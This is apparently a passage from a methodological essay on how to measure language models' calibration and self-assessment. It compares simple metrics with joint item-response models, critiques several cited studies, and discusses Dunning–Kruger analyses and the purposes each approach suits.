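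Gemini's scores probably have a simpler explanation, as its LCAE may mainly reflect how often it claimed to be certain. With natural logarithms, a model that keeps its confidence between 1% and 99% can't score above 4.6, so Gemini's 5.87 means that its confidence sometimes fell outside that range. It may well have stated exactly 0% or 100%, as its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in Dai and Wang's tests. Neither LCAE nor the confidence line can use these values directly, and Chen and colleagues don't say what they replaced them with. For a model that states 100% on an item it has an 80% chance of solving, the score is 1.4 if the replacement is 99.9%, and 6.9 if the replacement is one part in 10¹⁵ below 100%.

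The improvement from the hint is also hard to interpret, because the hint and the target come from the same Rasch fit. If the test-takers' abilities have a standard deviation of 1, then on a question of difficulty 1 the hint is that 70% of answers are wrong, and the target for a model of average ability is 73%. That model could copy the hint without assessing itself and still score only 0.003 above the floor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using the same models for both the hint and the target may introduce bias.

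*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* avoids part of this circularity by leaving out the model under study when calculating difficulty. Doing the same for the hint would keep a model's own results out of it, but the hint would still reveal most of the target. A better test would take the hint from other models and check whether the resulting confidences predict the model's actual results on new questions better than the hint alone.

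Chen and colleagues already have the data for a more informative analysis. They could fit a confidence line for each model, with an extra parameter δ for how much confidence differs between right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions. The line would show whether Gemini is too confident everywhere or only on hard questions, and δ would show whether GPT-5 is less confident when it is wrong. LCAE combines all of this into one number that doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

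### Partial fits and a test on people

No study appears to have fitted a language model's results and stated confidences together to estimate both its ability and its self-predicted ability, though some come close. Takayama and Shimizu combined graded answers with the probabilities that models assigned to the correct option, but these are not self-predictions. Moran and Whiting analysed confidence and results separately and then compared the factors.

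*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) fits one regression to language models' errors and another to how often they hedged. Both allow for differences between models and between questions. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 2.8 in log-odds. Joining the regressions would show whether the questions that cause errors also cause hedging, but the study had only five models, too few to show whether error-prone models hedge more. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) also uses a hierarchical item response model, but it predicts human judges' verdicts from confidence scores and has no parameter for the ability of the model that gave the answers.

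The largest comparison of a latent measure with a simple one involved people. *Does ‘online confidence’ predict application success and later academic performance* (Tiffin and Paton, 2019) studied 56,785 applicants to UK medical schools, who rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each question in one section of an admissions test. The simple measure was the calibration gap with its sign reversed, so that positive values meant underconfidence. For the latent measure, Tiffin and Paton fitted a 2PL model to the answers, calculated each applicant's log-odds of success on every question, and correlated these log-odds with the applicant's confidence ratings.

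| | Simple measure | Latent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with score on the same section | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Correlation with a habit of choosing extreme ratings | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| Predicted passing the first year at the first attempt | Yes, weakly | No |

The latent measure was less related than the simple measure to ability and to how applicants used the rating scale, as its designers intended. But it predicted none of the later academic results. Among students with first-year results, each extra point of underconfidence on the simple measure was associated with 3.24 times the odds of passing, after controlling for their score on that section. A full point is much larger than the typical difference of 0.21, which would multiply the odds by about 1.3. The relationship was no longer significant after Tiffin and Paton controlled for the students' backgrounds.

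The study isn't a fair test of self-predicted ability, because the latent measure discards each applicant's average confidence. The measure therefore can't be used to tell whether applicants overestimated themselves, only whether they noticed which questions were hard. The study does show that a measure can become less dependent on ability without becoming more useful.

### Are weaker models more overconfident?

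A joint model might be more useful for deciding whether weaker language models overestimate themselves more than stronger ones do, as the Dunning–Kruger effect would suggest. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The small models Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's estimates were more accurate. Models were also more overconfident in languages where they did badly, such as COBOL and Prolog, a pattern that looks like the hard-easy effect.

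Much of the evidence is weak. The study had models state a probability with each answer and also choose which question in a pair they were more confident about. The researchers turned these choices into scores and rescaled them so that each model's lowest score was 0 and its highest was 1. This tends to put every model's average near the middle, whatever the model believes about its ability. If the average is 0.5, a model that solves 30% of the questions will look overconfident by 20 percentage points, and one that solves 80% will look underconfident by 30.

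The study's correlations don't test the effect either, because they relate performance to the difference between the two kinds of confidence, not between confidence and accuracy. The main correlation is +0.775, so the two kinds of confidence differed more where performance was better. The study also reports identical correlations and p-values for the six models and the 37 languages. The p-value of about 0.00000002 fits 37 data points, but with six it would be roughly 0.1.

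The plots of stated confidence show weaker models overestimating themselves more, but identical self-predictions would be enough to produce this pattern. If every model's stated confidence averages 75%, models that solve 40%, 60% and 90% of the items will have calibration gaps of +35, +15 and −15 points, even though their average predictions carry no information about which model is stronger.

This pattern persists on the latent scale. If all the models have the same confidence line, they have the same self-predicted ability θ*, so the ability gap θ* − θ falls by one unit for every unit increase in θ. The slope of θ* against θ is more informative. A slope of 1 means that stronger and weaker models are equally overconfident, and a slope of 0 means that self-predictions are unrelated to ability. If the slope is between 0 and 1, stronger models rate themselves higher, but by less than the actual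 difference in ability.

Error in measured ability can create the same pattern even when every model has the same ability gap. A model that scores low by chance looks both weaker and more overconfident than it is. Suppose the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and every model overestimates its ability by 0.5. With ten items per model, the standard error of each ability is about 0.7. A model that appears to be one unit below average will then have an apparent gap of 0.83, on average, instead of 0.5. With 100 items the apparent gap is 0.55, so this artefact matters when agents are tested on a few long tasks but hardly at all on large benchmarks.

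One remedy is to use some items to measure ability and different ones to measure overconfidence. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) did this with 151 people, using 48 visual puzzles to measure skill and another 90 to compare people's estimated scores with their real ones. Less skilled people still overestimated their scores more, with a rank correlation of −0.43. But they were less confident on average, and their M-ratios were no worse. They seem to have known that they were doing badly but not lowered their estimates enough. Jansen and colleagues did find that low scorers were worse at recognising their mistakes, but allowing for this barely improved their model's predictions.

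A hierarchical model makes a similar correction without splitting the items. In the ten-item example, it moves an ability estimate of −1 to about −0.67, because part of that low result is probably bad luck. The average ability gap of models with that result is then 0.5, the correct value. But if the models all have the same confidence line, the hierarchical model correctly keeps the relationship between ability and overconfidence.

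Limits on the scale can also contribute, since someone who scores 98% can't overestimate their score by much. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, argue that these limits fully explain the effect among 665 students who predicted their exam grades. That seems too strong, because to match the students' predictions almost perfectly, they had to assume errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the real differences between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of only about 13.

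*LifeEval*, the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, avoids these problems because its success rates come from life tables. Ten of the 11 models had an average chance of being right between 53.0% and 54.5%, but their average confidence ranged from 49.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.8% for Claude Haiku 3. Differences in performance on the test can't explain this. General ability might, since the reasoning models' confidence was accurate on average while the other models were overconfident by 14 points. But developers also train reasoning models differently, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ability from that of training.

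More models would help, but a correlation across models is very imprecise. Statisticians usually calculate its 95% interval with Fisher's transformation:

atanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)

and then convert the two limits back with tanh. If 20 models show a correlation of −0.3 between ability and overconfidence, the interval runs from −0.66 to +0.16. If the models come from a few developers and are worth only eight independent ones, it runs from −0.83 to +0.51. Even a correlation of −0.8 among six models is compatible with no relationship at all. If the true correlation were −0.3, a study of 20 independent models would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it, and estimating it to within 0.1 would take more than 300 models. These figures assume that the researcher knows each model's ability and overconfidence exactly.

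The same imprecision applies to the claim by Chen and colleagues that ability and self-assessment are not consistently related. Gemini's result shows that an able model can score badly on LCAE. But even a correlation of zero across their 20 models would be compatible with a true correlation of up to 0.44 in either direction.

### Choosing an approach by purpose

The joint model's value depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and simple metrics can sometimes be enough. Testing the model's predictions on held-out data (data not used to fit it) can show whether it is worth the extra effort.

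| Purpose | Better choice | Data needed | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring one deployed model | Simple metrics | A few hundred graded answers from current use | Predict next month's successes |
| Comparing models on different tests | Joint model | Items that both models attempted, or other models that took both tests | Predict each model's gap on the test it didn't take |
| Predicting behaviour on harder tasks | Joint model, cautiously | Items of widely varying difficulty, and difficulty labels for the new tasks | Fit the easier items and predict the harder ones |
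| Explaining miscalibration | Joint model and experiments | Several models, repeated attempts and more than one kind of question | Predict the effect of a change |

A company that **monitors one deployed model** mainly wants to know how often the model is wrong when it says it is right. If the model solves about 80% of requests, 400 graded answers are enough to estimate its calibration gap to within about 4 points. Simple metrics can also help in choosing how to obtain confidence. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared several methods for models that grade students' answers. Asking models to state their confidence gave the lowest ECE on all three datasets, averaging 0.142 for large models and 0.197 for small ones.

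The company should measure discrimination too. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) points out that models with the same ECE can differ in how useful their confidence is for deciding which answers to accept. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 answers right. One states 80% every time, while the other states 95% on 80 answers and 20% on the rest, and is right at those rates. Both models have an ECE of zero. A person who checks the second model's 20 least confident answers will find 16 of its 20 mistakes. The first model's answers all have the same confidence, so checking 20 of them will find only about four of its 20 mistakes.

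If the calibration gap suddenly grows, the company will want to know whether the AI has changed or the requests have become harder. A joint model could help, but running a fixed set of items every month is easier. To justify a joint model here, the company would have to show that it predicts next month's successes better than an ordinary calibration curve from the same data.

Simple metrics are unreliable for comparing models that took different tests, because differences between the tests can reverse the result. The easiest solution is often to give both models the same test. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' benchmark, for example, 15 models answered the same 200 private questions, so a Brier score is enough to compare their forecasts on those questions, though it still mixes accuracy with self-assessment. The joint model is more useful when running every model on every item would be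 too expensive, as with long agent tasks, or when a developer won't share its test.

An evaluator can check the joint model by imitating this situation with complete data. They keep one model's results and confidences on the easier half of the items and another model's on the harder half, and hide the rest. Other models' results on all the items connect the two halves. The joint model then predicts each model's calibration gap on its hidden half. If it does no better than assuming that each model's gap is the same on both halves, it isn't worth the extra work.

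Hiding individual results at random is an easier test. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used it to compare a model with a single ability for all subjects and a model with separate abilities for STEM and other subjects. The researchers hid 5% of the results, about 704,000, before fitting. The two-ability model predicted them better, by far more than chance would explain. But log-likelihood improved by only 243.6 in total, or about 0.0003 per result, which would make no practical difference to most users. Evaluators should therefore report how much a joint model improves predictions as well as whether the improvement is statistically significant.

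The same study also shows how a complicated fit can go wrong. The researchers tried to explain item difficulty with a model that let the effects of several item features vary between subjects. When they ran the fitting procedure for longer, two of the nine effects they were comparing changed sign. The intervals were also about ten times too narrow. They decided not to report the estimates, but an analyst who ran the procedure only once might have missed the problem.

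The joint model has its clearest advantage in predicting behaviour on harder tasks. In the earlier example, the model with ability 1 and the confidence line 1.2 − 0.6b has a calibration gap close to zero on a test with equal numbers of items at difficulties −2 and 0. A simple forecast would be that it stays calibrated, whereas the joint model would predict a gap of +23 points at difficulty 3. That prediction is right if the confidence line stays straight, but if stated confidence never falls below 60%, the gap will be +48 points.

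Confidence may also depend on something different when tasks are unfamiliar. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) examined language models trained to predict their own accuracy. Their confidence followed how often they were right on questions similar to those in training, but on less similar questions it followed how consistently they gave the same answer. A model that consistently makes the same mistake on unfamiliar questions would then be confident and wrong, and a line fitted to familiar questions wouldn't reveal this.

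The forecast also needs difficulty labels for tasks that no model has attempted, and human labels are a rough guide at best. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, the share of language models that failed a mathematics problem had a rank correlation with human difficulty labels of 0.35 on one dataset and 0.54 on another. An evaluator can test the procedure by fitting the joint model to the easiest two-thirds of the items, then predicting confidences and results on the rest using only human labels for their difficulty. To justify needing data from other models, the joint model should predict better than two separate curves fitted to the same model's successes and confidences.

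Simple metrics can show that a model is overconfident, but explaining miscalibration requires separating its possible causes. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% across the six language models, and stated confidence was much better at predicting which model had given it than whether the answer was right. A joint model would attribute such differences mainly to the intercepts α. It could also show whether confidence falls too slowly as items get harder, and whether it contains information about that particular model. Distinguishing misjudged ability from misjudged difficulty would still require further questions, such as predictions about another model.

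An explanation of a model's miscalibration should predict what happens when the evaluator changes something. If the model's only fault is that its confidence is too high by a constant amount in log-odds, subtracting that amount should calibrate it on a new test, however hard the items are. If its confidence varies too little with difficulty because it can't tell which items are hard, accurate difficulty hints should raise its confidence on easy items and lower it on hard ones. If its confidence varies too little because it habitually states numbers near 90%, the hints should have little effect, but its choices between bets should still vary with difficulty.
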